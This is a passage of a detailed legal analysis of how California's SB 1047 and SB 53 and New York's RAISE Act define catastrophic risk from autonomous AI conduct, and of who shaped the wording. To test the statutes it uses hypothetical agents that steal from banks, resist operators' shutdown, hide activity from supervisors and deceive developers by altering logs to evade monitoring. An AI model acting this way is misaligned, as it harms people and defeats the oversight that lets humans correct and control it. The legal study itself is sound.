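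Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated their July argument that a frontier model can write malware, but writing malware for a hacker to use does not satisfy the new wording. Their other July argument, that models can work with little or no prompting, fits the September text better.

When a model carries out a cyberattack alone, the crime condition does not apply, so nobody has to decide what state of mind to assume. But the Act does not define "cyberattack". For example, a hospital might hire a firm to test its network for weaknesses, and the firm's AI agent might disable the network by mistake, causing dozens of deaths. Because the hospital agreed to the test, there may have been no crime. Whether there was a cyberattack would depend on whether the word implies a hostile purpose.

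### From capability to conduct

The September amendments removed the July term "dangerous capabilities" and moved its list into the definition of catastrophic risk, with cyberattacks now in the autonomous-conduct clause. Committee staff described this as "collapsing" one definition into the other, but it also changed what the clause covers. The harm must now come from an incident in which a model actually does one of the listed things. A prosecutor could no longer argue that a theft directed by a human counts because the model could have carried it out alone.

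The Act also leaves out the duty, in the July version, to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed a threshold for a dangerous capability. Large developers must still publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and summarise their assessments of each new model. They therefore still have reason to test whether an agent could steal or kill, but the test is now whether it could do so with no meaningful human control.

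By September, the bill covered only harm from a single incident and no longer included harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". If an agent stole $1.2 billion in thousands of small transfers, a developer could now argue that each transfer was a separate incident.

### The exclusions

The September amendments excluded four kinds of risk or loss.

The first exclusion covers information that a model outputs if people can get it in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Those words deal with a problem committee staff had noticed in June 2024, that SB 1047's exclusion did not address public information that came from another AI. The exclusion mainly affects the part of the definition on weapons. When an agent steals money, the harm comes from what it does, so a library book describing the same method would not help the developer.

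The Act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Without this exclusion, the clause might cover a military operation that used a model to attack a foreign power grid with no meaningful human control. Anthropic had asked for a military and intelligence exclusion in SB 1047 and did not get it. SB 53's exclusion is broader, but there is no record that Anthropic requested it. Separately, the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

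The third exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. SB 1047 had a similar rule. The exclusion adds fairly little to SB 53, because the main definition already requires the developer's activities to contribute materially to the harm, but it does make clear that the model itself must have contributed.

A fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. If an agent steals $600 million from a bank and the bank's shares then lose $3 billion in value, only the $600 million counts, which is below the threshold. The exclusion could also leave out market manipulation by a trading model, if investors' only losses come from a fall in share prices. Committee staff called the exclusion a clarification in one part of their analysis and an exemption in another.

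### Evading control

The definition still lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a separate item, although Chamber of Progress had complained that this was too abstract. The same thresholds of harm apply, but this item does not require that the model act without meaningful human oversight or that its conduct would be a crime if a human did it.

The clause on evading control can therefore cover disasters that do not involve a listed crime. If an agent running a chemical plant overrode its operators' attempts to shut it down, and a leak then killed 60 people, nobody would have to decide whether a human in its place would have been guilty of murder. The clause can also cover an agent that hides its activities from people who are supervising it properly. The autonomous-conduct clause would not apply if their supervision counted as meaningful, but the agent may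 well have evaded their control.

The item probably does not apply when a human removes the controls. If a thief copies a model from a developer's servers, the developer loses control of it, but the model has not evaded anything. The case is less clear when a customer uses prompts to get a model past its safeguards. The developer would say that the customer had evaded its control and the model had followed instructions.

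### Incidents that fall short of a catastrophe

The Act requires all frontier developers, including those with less than $500 million in revenue, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. One category is harm from a catastrophic risk. Two others cover a model acting on its own, even when its conduct does not meet the autonomous-conduct clause.

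Loss of control counts if it causes even one death or bodily injury, whether or not the model did anything criminal. If a warehouse robot running on a frontier model ignored a command to stop and broke a worker's arm, the developer would probably have to report it.

Under SB 53, a model's deception can count as a critical safety incident even if it causes no injury or loss. The model must have deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that altered its activity logs to keep its access to a payment system might qualify even if no money was missing.

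The September amendments narrowed two categories of incident, loss of control and deception. Under the July text, loss of control counted even if it caused only financial damage, and deception counted whether or not it showed an increased risk. Staff summarised the changes as limiting certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", which is accurate for loss of control but not for deception.

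These changes mostly affect financial losses. If an agent got out of control and lost a customer $400 million, the July text would have required a report. Under the Act, the developer need not report it unless the agent also injured someone or deceived the developer in the way described. The deception category covers only deception of the developer, so deceiving the customer would not trigger a report.

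The Act also covers models that developers use internally. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Their published frameworks must describe how they manage this risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The July version would have made the assessments themselves public, but the Act keeps the summaries confidential, so outsiders may learn little about how an agent behaved before its release.

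### A second definition for whistleblowers

The Act contains the autonomous-conduct clause twice. The second copy, in the Labor Code, determines which employee warnings the law protects. It covers any foundation model a frontier developer makes, including those below the computing threshold. Wiener told the committee that the whistleblower protections applied to smaller models so that employees who saw a danger could speak up more widely.

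In other ways, the protection became narrower. It no longer covers contractors, and it applies only to employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The catastrophic risk they report must also pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, which the July version did not require.

The extra requirement could exclude purely financial crimes. An engineer who believes an agent could steal $1 billion has found a catastrophic risk, but may struggle to show that the theft would endanger public health or safety. The engineer would still have protection for reporting that the company had broken the Act, for example by ignoring its own published framework.

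### The September negotiations

The amendments of September 5 were so extensive that the Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee. At its hearing on September 11, the committee gave two witnesses per side two minutes each, then approved the bill 12 to 1. Nobody at the hearing discussed the autonomy condition. The Assembly passed the bill on September 12.

Governor Newsom's office took part in the negotiations. Wiener told the committee that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" before making the floor amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also said the final changes came from negotiations with the administration and stakeholders. He said the changes dealt with good-faith concerns about large developers, added requirements for smaller ones and brought the bill closer to the working group's report. Neither said which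 changes the governor's office had asked for.

Committee staff listed thirteen ways amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The list includes dropping independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. One item is "narrowing and refining various definitions", but the only example is the removal of the separate definition of dangerous capabilities. The staff quoted the new autonomy condition without mentioning that it had changed. The Assembly's floor analysis repeats the list and adds no explanation.

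Staff sometimes said where a provision came from. In July, the privacy committee's analysis noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the $100 million revenue threshold when describing its own proposal for transparency rules. Neither September Assembly analysis gives a comparable source for the words "no meaningful".

### What each side wanted

The sponsors mainly defended the bill's overall design. Billen said many companies had already promised to test their models and be open about safety, and that SB 53 would hold them to those promises. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke about CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. In a letter quoted in the Senate floor analysis, the Secure AI Project praised the "tightly defined" list of incidents, but it was describing an earlier version of the bill, in which developers reported to the attorney general.

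Anthropic supported the bill. In a letter the committee quoted, it said it would prefer federal rules but did not want to wait for Congress. It contrasted SB 53's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill, and said that without such a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. It described catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to mass casualties or large financial losses, without mentioning autonomy or crime.

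The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association welcomed the recent changes but still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted it to cover risky models whatever the size of the developer, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms could build powerful ones. They also asked lawmakers to make clear that a developer was not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified.

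They also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents and no duty to explain redactions. They called quarterly summaries of internal risk unnecessary and the special whistleblower rules confusing. The extracts in the committee's analysis include no objection to the autonomy condition, the listed crimes or the treatment of cyberattacks.

By September, the bill had dropped assistance with cyberattacks, the phrase "limited human intervention" and harm from a course of conduct, all of which the Chamber and its allies had opposed in July. It kept extortion and theft by false pretense, although they had wanted to exclude blackmail and theft by deception.

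These matches and the staff's remark about opposition concerns make it likely that industry's complaints influenced the September definition, but they are weaker evidence that the complaints led to its exact wording. The coalition's July letter, as the committee quoted it, did not propose the words "no meaningful." The coalition's complaint that the earlier clause described existing software also applies to the new wording, since a computer virus can spread without any human supervision.

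None of the largest AI companies except Anthropic were on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, and Wiener replied that he could not speak for them.

### Who chose "no meaningful"

None of the analyses, quoted letters or hearing testimony attributes the words "no meaningful" to a named person, company or office. The governor's office helped negotiate the amendments, and the trade groups had disliked the old phrase, but either could have accepted wording that someone else proposed.

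New York is a plausible source for the words "no meaningful", because its legislature had passed them in the same part of its own definition three months earlier. Privacy committee staff compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act in July and September, but both comparisons link to the outdated A print of the New York bill, which still had "limited human intervention". The September comparison also credits the bill with whistleblower protections that New York's legislature had removed before passage. If the phrase came from New York, it probably reached the drafters through something other than these comparisons.

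## The RAISE Act from December 2025 to March 2026: New York adopts California's definition

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, in the form the legislature had passed in June. That text still had New York's own definition of critical harm, but she and the legislature had agreed to replace it with one based on California's SB 53. Legislators introduced the replacement in January 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27.

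### From the governor's draft to the final law

New York bills can wait months for the governor to request them, but IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that the RAISE Act would have died if Hochul had not acted by the end of the year. She requested it on December 8, which gave her until December 19 to decide, and sent legislators a draft that replaced the bill's entire text. City & State reporters saw the draft, and their article *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reports that the new text came almost verbatim from California's SB 53. Three people with knowledge of the talks said a veto was likely if this was her final offer, because legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy.

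The two sides reached an agreement on the last day, December 19, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025).

At first the public had only an outline of the deal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's signing memorandum, which describes published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office, but not the definition of harm. The law firm's comparison of the two states lists the lower fines from the December deal beside New York's old threshold of 100 deaths. The exact wording became public on January 6, when legislators introduced A9449, the Assembly version of the chapter amendment.

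The amendment left out one term in the memorandum. Under that term, if an outside party had modified a model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of what the developer knew. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, considered this an important protection against liability. The amendment does keep a provision from June that lets developers argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

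The legislature did not explain the new definition when it voted. Senators passed the amendment 58 to 1 on January 28, without debate and among many other bills, according to the transcript in the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026). The one opponent, Senator Walczyk, also voted against several other changes to 2025 laws that afternoon, so his vote is weak evidence of his views on AI.

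The Assembly passed the amendment on March 11, but the bill tracker PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models* shows that it did not reach Hochul until March 20. The June text had taken effect on March 19, the date the law firm Alston & Bird had given. New York's ban on releasing dangerous models was technically in force for eight days. The amendment then moved the act's start date to January 1, 2027, and repealed the June text as of the same day, so that the old definition would not apply again.

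### What happened to the clause

The New York State Senate's chapter amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), changed almost every part of the definition that the New York State Assembly had passed in June 2025.

| Part of the definition | June 2025 text | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Autonomy condition | "no meaningful human intervention" | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
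| Crime condition | Penal Law crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Cyberattacks | Not listed | Listed, under the autonomy condition |
| Evading control | Not listed | Listed separately |
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Events counted | No stated limit | One incident |
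| Harm inflicted by another person | Special test | No special test |

The new crime condition is much narrower. California's list of four crimes leaves out arson and manslaughter, both of which the June text covered.

The autonomy condition is narrower too, because meaningful oversight or supervision now takes a model's conduct outside the clause even if nobody intervenes.

Other changes widened the definition. A single incident that kills 60 people now meets the threshold. A model that evades the control of its developer or user can also pose a catastrophic risk, even if its conduct is not criminal.

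Adding cyberattacks made less difference, because the old clause already covered some of them. The main change is that the crime condition no longer applies to them. The definition leaves out attacks that a person closely directs, and the act's fines are for failures such as not publishing or not reporting, rather than for the damage an attack does. Bloomberg Government therefore overstated the change when it reported that developers would be "liable for cyberattacks" enabled by their systems.

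New York also dropped the special test for harm inflicted by another person. If an AI agent paid someone to blow up a bridge and 120 people died, the state would no longer have to show that better precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. The amended definition requires only a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities would materially contribute to the deaths.

### The two enacted definitions, word by word

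The two laws define catastrophic risk in the same words, including the autonomous-conduct clause and the three exclusions within the definition. New York writes "fifty" where SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has "50", and omits the figure that California puts in brackets after "one billion dollars". The other differences are in the lettering and punctuation of the lists. Both laws also exclude falls in the value of equity, in a separate section.

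Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* tells companies that the two states' laws use the same definition. But the same words could produce different results in each state.

Neither clause specifies whose criminal law defines the four crimes, and a court would probably use its own state's. Recklessly injuring someone can be assault in New York, but recklessness alone is not enough in California. Suppose a model drives two full buses into floodwater despite a warning, seriously injuring 60 passengers. If a human driver would have been reckless to do the same, the model's conduct could meet the crime condition in New York but not in California. New York's act does not say that it means California's crimes, though a developer might argue that the legislature intended this because it copied California's clause.

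The copied list also fits New York's legal terms poorly. In New York, the main offence of stealing is larceny, and extortion is one way of committing it. A court would very likely read "theft" as including larceny, so this difference in wording would not exclude the bank's agent from the clause.

The rest of each law may affect how courts and officials interpret the clause. California's act requires courts to read its provisions liberally, which makes it harder for a developer to rely on token supervision. New York's act has no such requirement, but it gives the state's new office a general power to write rules implementing the act. The office might use that power to explain what counts as meaningful oversight or a cyberattack, though it could not rewrite the definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that California's agency has no similar power.

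New York's office can also recommend changes to any part of the act in the yearly reports it must publish from 2028. California's yearly review covers only the definitions that determine which models and developers the law applies to.

The states' opening findings also differ. In SB 53, California warned of catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York copied that sentence only as far as "catastrophic risks". The omission does not change the definition, which still covers models that evade control, but it leaves New York courts with less guidance about the purpose of that part.

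### What the state lost with the old definition

The amendment removed the June act's ban on deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its separate duty to put safeguards in place against such a risk.

Suppose a developer tests an agent in a simulated bank, and the agent steals in one run out of twenty. Under the June text, the attorney general could have argued that releasing the agent was illegal. Under the amended act, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results, but may still release the agent unless its own published framework rules out releasing such a model. The act requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so its strictness here depends on what each company has promised.

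The amended act also weakens enforcement. It cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of those in the June text, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It drops a provision that let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to stop violating the act. This leaves only fines, which the attorney general can seek only from large developers.

The law now covers fewer developers. Its heavier duties now depend on yearly revenue rather than spending on computing power, so a company that builds a powerful model but earns little is exempt from them. The amendment also dropped a rule on "knowledge distillation", the use of a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Legislators had included it partly to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek.

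The legislature removed outside audits and whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act six months before the December deal, so the text Hochul signed contained neither. MultiState correctly attributes the cuts to that earlier amendment, but some accounts attribute them to the deal. Cooley lists both provisions among those the later amendment removed, and Davis Wright Tremaine described the audit rule as part of the act that Hochul signed.

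### What New York kept and added

New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Hochul's first draft would have extended to 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If $1.2 billion vanished from the bank over a weekend and the developer's engineers found on Monday that its agent had probably taken the money, the developer would have until Thursday to report it. In California, it would have 15 days from discovering the incident.

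The deadline is the same as in the June text, but developers have to report fewer kinds of events. Under the June text, a developer might have had to report an agent that secretly moved $5,000 to its own account. The amended act uses California's list of incidents, so the developer would have to report that transfer only if, for example, the agent had also deceived the developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

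A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. It may pass them to the attorney general and other agencies, and may require developers to report or publish more than the act lists. Large developers must register with the office every two years, name their major owners and pay a share of its costs. A developer that fails to register faces a fine of $1,000 a day.

New York also changed the wording of the rule on safety frameworks. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" catastrophic risks, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The difference could matter for the autonomous-conduct clause, although Morrison Foerster calls the two states' framework requirements identical. A general account of how a company decides whether an agent could steal without supervision might satisfy California, but New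 York's attorney general could object that it lacked detail.

New York's office must also agree before a large developer can summarize the risks from its internal use of models on a schedule other than quarterly. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule as long as it tells the state in writing.

### Who pushed for California's text

New York's new definition can be traced to Hochul's office, which proposed in its December draft to replace the whole act with California's language. No published account of the talks mentions a separate argument over the autonomy condition, the crime condition or the number of deaths.

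Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and startups were urging major changes to the bill and suggesting that it follow California's SB 53 more closely. Julie Samuels, the head of Tech:NYC, said New York could create a national standard by adopting a framework similar to the one California was already implementing.

But Hochul's draft may have gone further than the trade group wanted. In a Transformer article on the draft, Lapowsky cites sources who said Tech:NYC had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. The sources did not say which language, and Tech:NYC declined to comment.

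The industry's campaign groups were more hostile to the bill. American Innovators, a group aligned with Andreessen Horowitz, texted New Yorkers, urging them to oppose it. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the same firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running advertisements against Bores, who was running for Congress. They appeared the week of Hochul's draft, many months before the primary, and Lapowsky thought they might have been timed to influence the governor. One source who had seen the draft said their "gut reaction" was that the fund had scared Hochul.

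Hochul also received political donations while the bill awaited her decision. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her. Supporters of the bill had also held fundraisers for her, and Lapowsky reported that one hosted by Bores raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on government decisions. Since both sides raised money for her, the fundraisers alone do not explain why she chose California's text.

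Federal pressure was also growing. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered burdensome. Some people had already proposed SB 53 as the basis for a national standard. A New York law that matched it would add less to the differences between state laws that Trump objected to in the order. However, Hochul had sent her draft two days before he signed the order, though he had announced that week that it was coming.

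The sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, had wanted to treat California's law as a minimum to build on. City & State credits legislators with winning back the 72-hour deadline, the requirement to report on a reasonable belief, the stronger wording on frameworks and the new office. Legislators did not win back the deployment ban or the broader coverage of developers. Berman and Oberfield add that Hochul pressed hard for lower penalties. The final penalties, up to $3 million for repeat violations, are far below the June figures but above the $1 million cap in her draft.

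### The dispute over alignment

The case for a shared definition is strongest for companies that must comply with both laws. If New York had kept its June definition, a developer would have had to consider four named crimes and cyberattacks for California, and a much longer list of crimes for New York. The two states would also have set different thresholds for deaths and treated human supervision differently. With one definition, a developer can design one set of tests and use most of the results in both states.

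Tech:NYC welcomed the signing as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" while Congress had not acted. The law only partly does this, since developers still face different reporting deadlines, registration rules and fines in the two states.

Critics answered that a copy of California's law would add little. Large developers already had to follow SB 53, which took effect a year before the amended RAISE Act was due to, and New Yorkers can also read what developers publish for California. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between Hochul's draft and a veto. This criticism was fair to the draft, which mainly added enforcement by New York's attorney general, but is less fair to the final law, which has a faster reporting deadline and an office that can make new rules.

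One source told Lapowsky that dropping the rule on knowledge distillation had "let China off the hook". City & State noted that the revenue threshold would also leave out Chinese companies that build powerful models but earn less. The amended act still requires a company below that threshold to report incidents if it develops, deploys or operates a model in New York that exceeds the computing threshold. But it would not have to publish a safety framework, and the attorney general could not fine it under the act for failing to report.

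Another complaint was that developers would have to report incidents only after harm had occurred. Lapowsky and City & State described the California-based draft this way. That is true of most of the listed incidents, but a developer must also report a model that deceives it in the way described above, even if nobody has been harmed.

When New York adopted California's list of crimes for the autonomous-conduct clause, it gave up a chance to influence how developers test agents nationwide, a drawback largely missing from the public debate. A company that serves the whole country would probably not build a separate agent for New York, so if the state had kept its longer list, developers might have tested all their agents for arson and reckless killing. Instead, New York's law now omitted the same crimes as California's.

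The sponsors still presented the outcome as a victory. Their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), listed "automated criminal activity" among the severe risks that developers would have to plan for. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". New York's law is stronger than California's on incident reporting and state oversight, but it has no special protection for employees who report dangers, and its definition of catastrophic risk is no broader. Bores claimed more narrowly that the deal had gone beyond SB 53 and shown that California's law was "merely a first step".

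## The versions compared

The autonomous-conduct clause went through nine main versions between February 2024 and March 2026, three in each bill.

| Version | Autonomy condition | Crime condition | Harm threshold | Cyberattacks | Main duty tied to the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 7, 2024 | "autonomously engages" | Any Penal Code violation | $500 million | Separate, on critical infrastructure | Limits on training and release |
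| SB 1047, June 20, 2024 | "autonomously engaging" | "Serious or violent felony" | Mass casualties or $500 million | Separate, on critical infrastructure | Ban on risky releases |
| SB 1047, August 2024 (final) | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Penal Code crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Mass casualties or $500 million | Separate, on critical infrastructure, including precise instructions | Ban on risky releases |
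| SB 53, February 27, 2025 | "limited human intervention" | Same as final SB 1047 | More than 100 people or $1 billion | Separate, of any kind | Protection for whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, March 5, 2025 | "limited human intervention" | Same, under New York's Penal Law | 100 people or $1 billion | Not listed | Ban on risky releases |
| RAISE Act, June 9, 2025 (passed) | "no meaningful human intervention" | Same, under New York's Penal Law | 100 people or $1 billion | Not listed | Ban on risky releases |
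| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | "limited human intervention" | Extortion, theft or a "serious or violent felony" | More than 100 people or $1 billion | Separate, including assisting in one | Disclosure and incident reports |
| SB 53, September 2025 (enacted) | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | Only under the autonomy condition | Disclosure and incident reports |
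| RAISE Act, March 2026 (amended) | Same as enacted SB 53 | Same as enacted SB 53 | Same as enacted SB 53 | Same as enacted SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reports |

Three invented cases show how much these differences matter. In each, the model and its developer are large enough for the law to apply. The cases involving theft assume that a court would call the agent's conduct theft, which most versions leave in doubt.

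### An unwatched theft

Eight of the nine versions would cover a theft in which a bank's payment agent, running unattended over a weekend, moves $1.2 billion into accounts from which the bank cannot recover it. The exception is the June 2024 text of SB 1047, solely because California's list of "serious or violent felonies" probably does not include theft without force or a firearm.

Enacted SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count only harm from "a single incident", so it could matter that the theft took two days. If the agent took $700 million on Saturday and $500 million on Sunday, the developer could argue that there were two incidents, each below the threshold. The better answer is that the theft was a single incident despite the overnight pause, because one agent carried it out with one set of credentials. This problem did not arise under SB 53's July text or New York's June text.

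The versions that restricted releases could have kept such an agent off the market. Under the two final laws, a developer that foresaw the theft could still release the agent if the developer's own safety framework allowed it.

### Unread approvals

In the second case, the agent groups its transfers into 60 batches, and a clerk approves each batch without opening it.

The February 2024 text is the hardest to apply, because a developer could argue that the clerk's approvals kept the agent from acting "autonomously", even though the agent alone decided where the money went. The June 2024 text still excludes the theft because of its crime list, regardless of what the clerk did. The final SB 1047 covers the theft most clearly.

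The three versions that refer to "limited human intervention" probably cover the incident too. The developer could argue that 60 approvals are a lot of interventions, but each took a second and changed nothing. That argument is weakest under SB 53's July text, which required only that the incident involve a model's capacity to steal with limited intervention.

The three versions with "no meaningful" probably lead to the same result. A court would more likely judge oversight by what the clerk did than by what the clerk had the power to do. The developer's best argument is that the approvals could have made a difference, because the clerk could have rejected any batch. But if an unused power to stop an agent counted as meaningful oversight, any agent with a stop button would fall outside the clause.

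### A directed attack on the power grid

In the third case, a hacker directs a model through each step of an attack that destroys $1.2 billion of power grid equipment. All three versions of SB 1047 cover the attack, as do the February and July versions of SB 53. The enacted version of SB 53 and all three versions of the RAISE Act do not.

A version covers this attack only if it lists cyberattacks separately, with no autonomy condition, as five of the nine do. Restoring the word "limited" to the final laws would not change the result, because a hacker who directs every step exercises a great deal of control.

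The final laws might cover the attack if the hacker were less involved. If the hacker only names the grid, and the model finds the weaknesses, writes the code and decides when to strike, the developer would have to make the weak argument that the order itself was meaningful oversight or intervention. The laws therefore mainly exclude attacks by models that still need a lot of guidance and attacks in which a careful hacker chooses to supervise a more capable model.

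### A smaller theft

If the unwatched agent steals $600 million instead of $1.2 billion, only the first and last versions of SB 1047 cover the theft. The June 2024 version still excludes it because of its crime list. The other six exclude it because the amount is below their dollar threshold.

The final text of SB 1047 would also have raised its dollar figures with inflation every year from 2026. At 3% inflation, the threshold would have passed $600 million after seven increases, and the theft would no longer have counted. The definition in SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, has no such adjustment, so inflation will gradually widen it as $1 billion comes to represent a smaller loss.

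The developer's duties before release concern risk, so they don't depend on the amount actually stolen. If the same agent could just as easily have taken $2 billion, the developer should have assessed that danger even though the theft was smaller. The actual loss matters more for incident reports. New York's June text would probably have required the developer to report the $600 million theft anyway, but the final laws generally would not.

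### Two readings of "no meaningful"

The choice between "limited" and "no meaningful" matters when a person does more than a clerk who reads nothing but less than a hacker who directs everything. It doesn't change any of these results.

For example, the clerk might read one batch in ten. On Saturday the clerk stops a payment to a misspelled company name, while the agent steals $1.2 billion through batches the clerk does not open. The clause would cover the theft if it said "limited human oversight", because checking a tenth of the batches is limited oversight. If it said "no meaningful human oversight", the developer could cite the stopped payment as evidence that the oversight was meaningful.

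This example supports the view that the new words sharply narrowed the clause. Checking a sample is an ordinary way to supervise payments, so the change might exclude many realistic thefts. The drafting history also supports this view. California lawmakers deleted "limited" in September 2025, before passing the bill, and courts often infer from such a deletion that lawmakers did not want the law to have the deleted meaning.

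Another view is that the new words mostly clarified the clause. A court might have rejected the broadest reading of "limited", which would have covered almost every commercial agent. The word "meaningful" also makes it harder for a developer to argue that approving many requests without reading them amounts to real control. Staff of the California Assembly privacy committee described the September changes as "narrowing and refining various definitions", which fits either view.

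The disagreement is largely about which activity a court examines. The clause covers a model "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If "conduct" means the agent's work over the whole weekend, the clerk's sampling was probably meaningful oversight. If it means the theft, there was no meaningful oversight, because the clerk never saw the stolen batches. The second reading fits the sentence better, since the crime condition applies to the same conduct and processing honest payments is not a crime. The change excludes far fewer thefts under that reading.

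The wording still leaves some cases in doubt. A clerk who read every stolen batch but believed the agent's false invoices oversaw the theft, and a criminal who redirected the agent partway through a theft intervened in it. The provision on models that evade control might cover the first theft but not the second, because in the second the agent followed the criminal's instructions.

The change in wording matters less before a model is released than after a theft. Before release, a developer cannot know how each customer will supervise an agent, and some customers will not supervise it at all. An agent that can steal under light supervision can usually steal under none, so the developer has to assess nearly the same risk under either wording. The exception is an agent designed so that nobody can run it without real supervision. After a theft, the developer has to decide whether that incident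 is reportable, and the answer may depend on the clerk's behaviour.

The new wording narrowed the clause, but "sharply" overstates how much it changed what developers must test and plan for. It affected reporting more, in cases where a person was paying attention and the theft happened anyway.

### What no court or regulator has decided

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator had decided what "meaningful" means in any version of the clause. They had had few chances, since only SB 53 had been in force for more than eight days.

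Neither final law specifies whose oversight counts. The clerk works for the bank, which has no duties of its own under New York's law because, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains, companies that only use other firms' models are not frontier developers. Whether the developer has to report the theft may therefore depend on how carefully a customer's staff checked their screens, which the developer may struggle to find out within 72 hours.

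Courts have also not decided whether a software fault can count as theft. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to set up procedures for distinguishing technical bugs from critical safety incidents, but the theft in the bank's case might be both. Nor have courts decided what counts as a cyberattack, or when a series of thefts is a single incident.

New York's new office could answer some of these questions by writing rules. A court will consider them only if an attorney general sues, for instance over a missing report or a gap in a safety framework. Until then, developers' published frameworks may be the only detailed interpretations of the clause.

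### Who asked for each change

The next table lists the main changes and anyone with a documented connection to them. "Strong" means a document or firsthand account links the person or group to the change. "Moderate" means a group complained about something specific, lawmakers then removed it, and official analyses say the amendments responded to opponents. "Weak" means the link is based on timing or a similar request made elsewhere.

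| Change | Who is documented as seeking it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024: mental state and type of harm added | Nobody beyond Wiener, who made the amendment | None for an outside request |
| SB 1047, June 2024: exemption for harms people could cause without the model replaced | Assembly privacy committee staff | Strong |
| SB 1047, June 2024: crimes limited to a "serious or violent felony" | The same committee, which gave no specific reason | Strong for the committee, none for an outside request |
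| SB 1047, June 2024: mass casualties added | The same committee. The Future of Life Institute had wanted the dollar threshold removed | Strong for the committee, weak for the institute |
| SB 1047, July or August 2024: "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Nobody | None |
| SB 1047, July or August 2024: crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Nobody | None |
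| SB 53, February 2025: catch-all for other grave harms left out | Anthropic had asked for this in SB 1047 | Weak |
| SB 53, February 2025: "limited human intervention" | Nobody | None |
| RAISE Act, June 2025: "no meaningful human intervention" | Nobody. The same print made concessions to industry | None for a named party, weak for a concession |
| RAISE Act, June 2025: stricter tests for harm by another person | The R Street coalition had objected to developers answering for others' misuse | Weak |
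| SB 53, July 2025: threshold lowered to 50 people, and murder and assault named | Nobody beyond the committee and Wiener, who accepted the amendments | None for an outside request |
| SB 53, September 2025: "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | CalChamber and its allies had objected to "limited human intervention" | Moderate for pressure to change it, none for the new words |
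| SB 53, September 2025: help with cyberattacks removed | CalChamber and its allies | Moderate |
| SB 53, September 2025: only single incidents counted | CalChamber and its allies | Moderate |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 to March 2026: California's definition adopted | Governor Hochul | Strong for the whole definition, none for individual phrases |

The September change on cyberattacks looks more like a compromise than a simple concession to the trade groups. They had suggested excluding cyber threats altogether, but the final text still covers attacks that a model carries out on its own.

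### Comparisons that blur the wording

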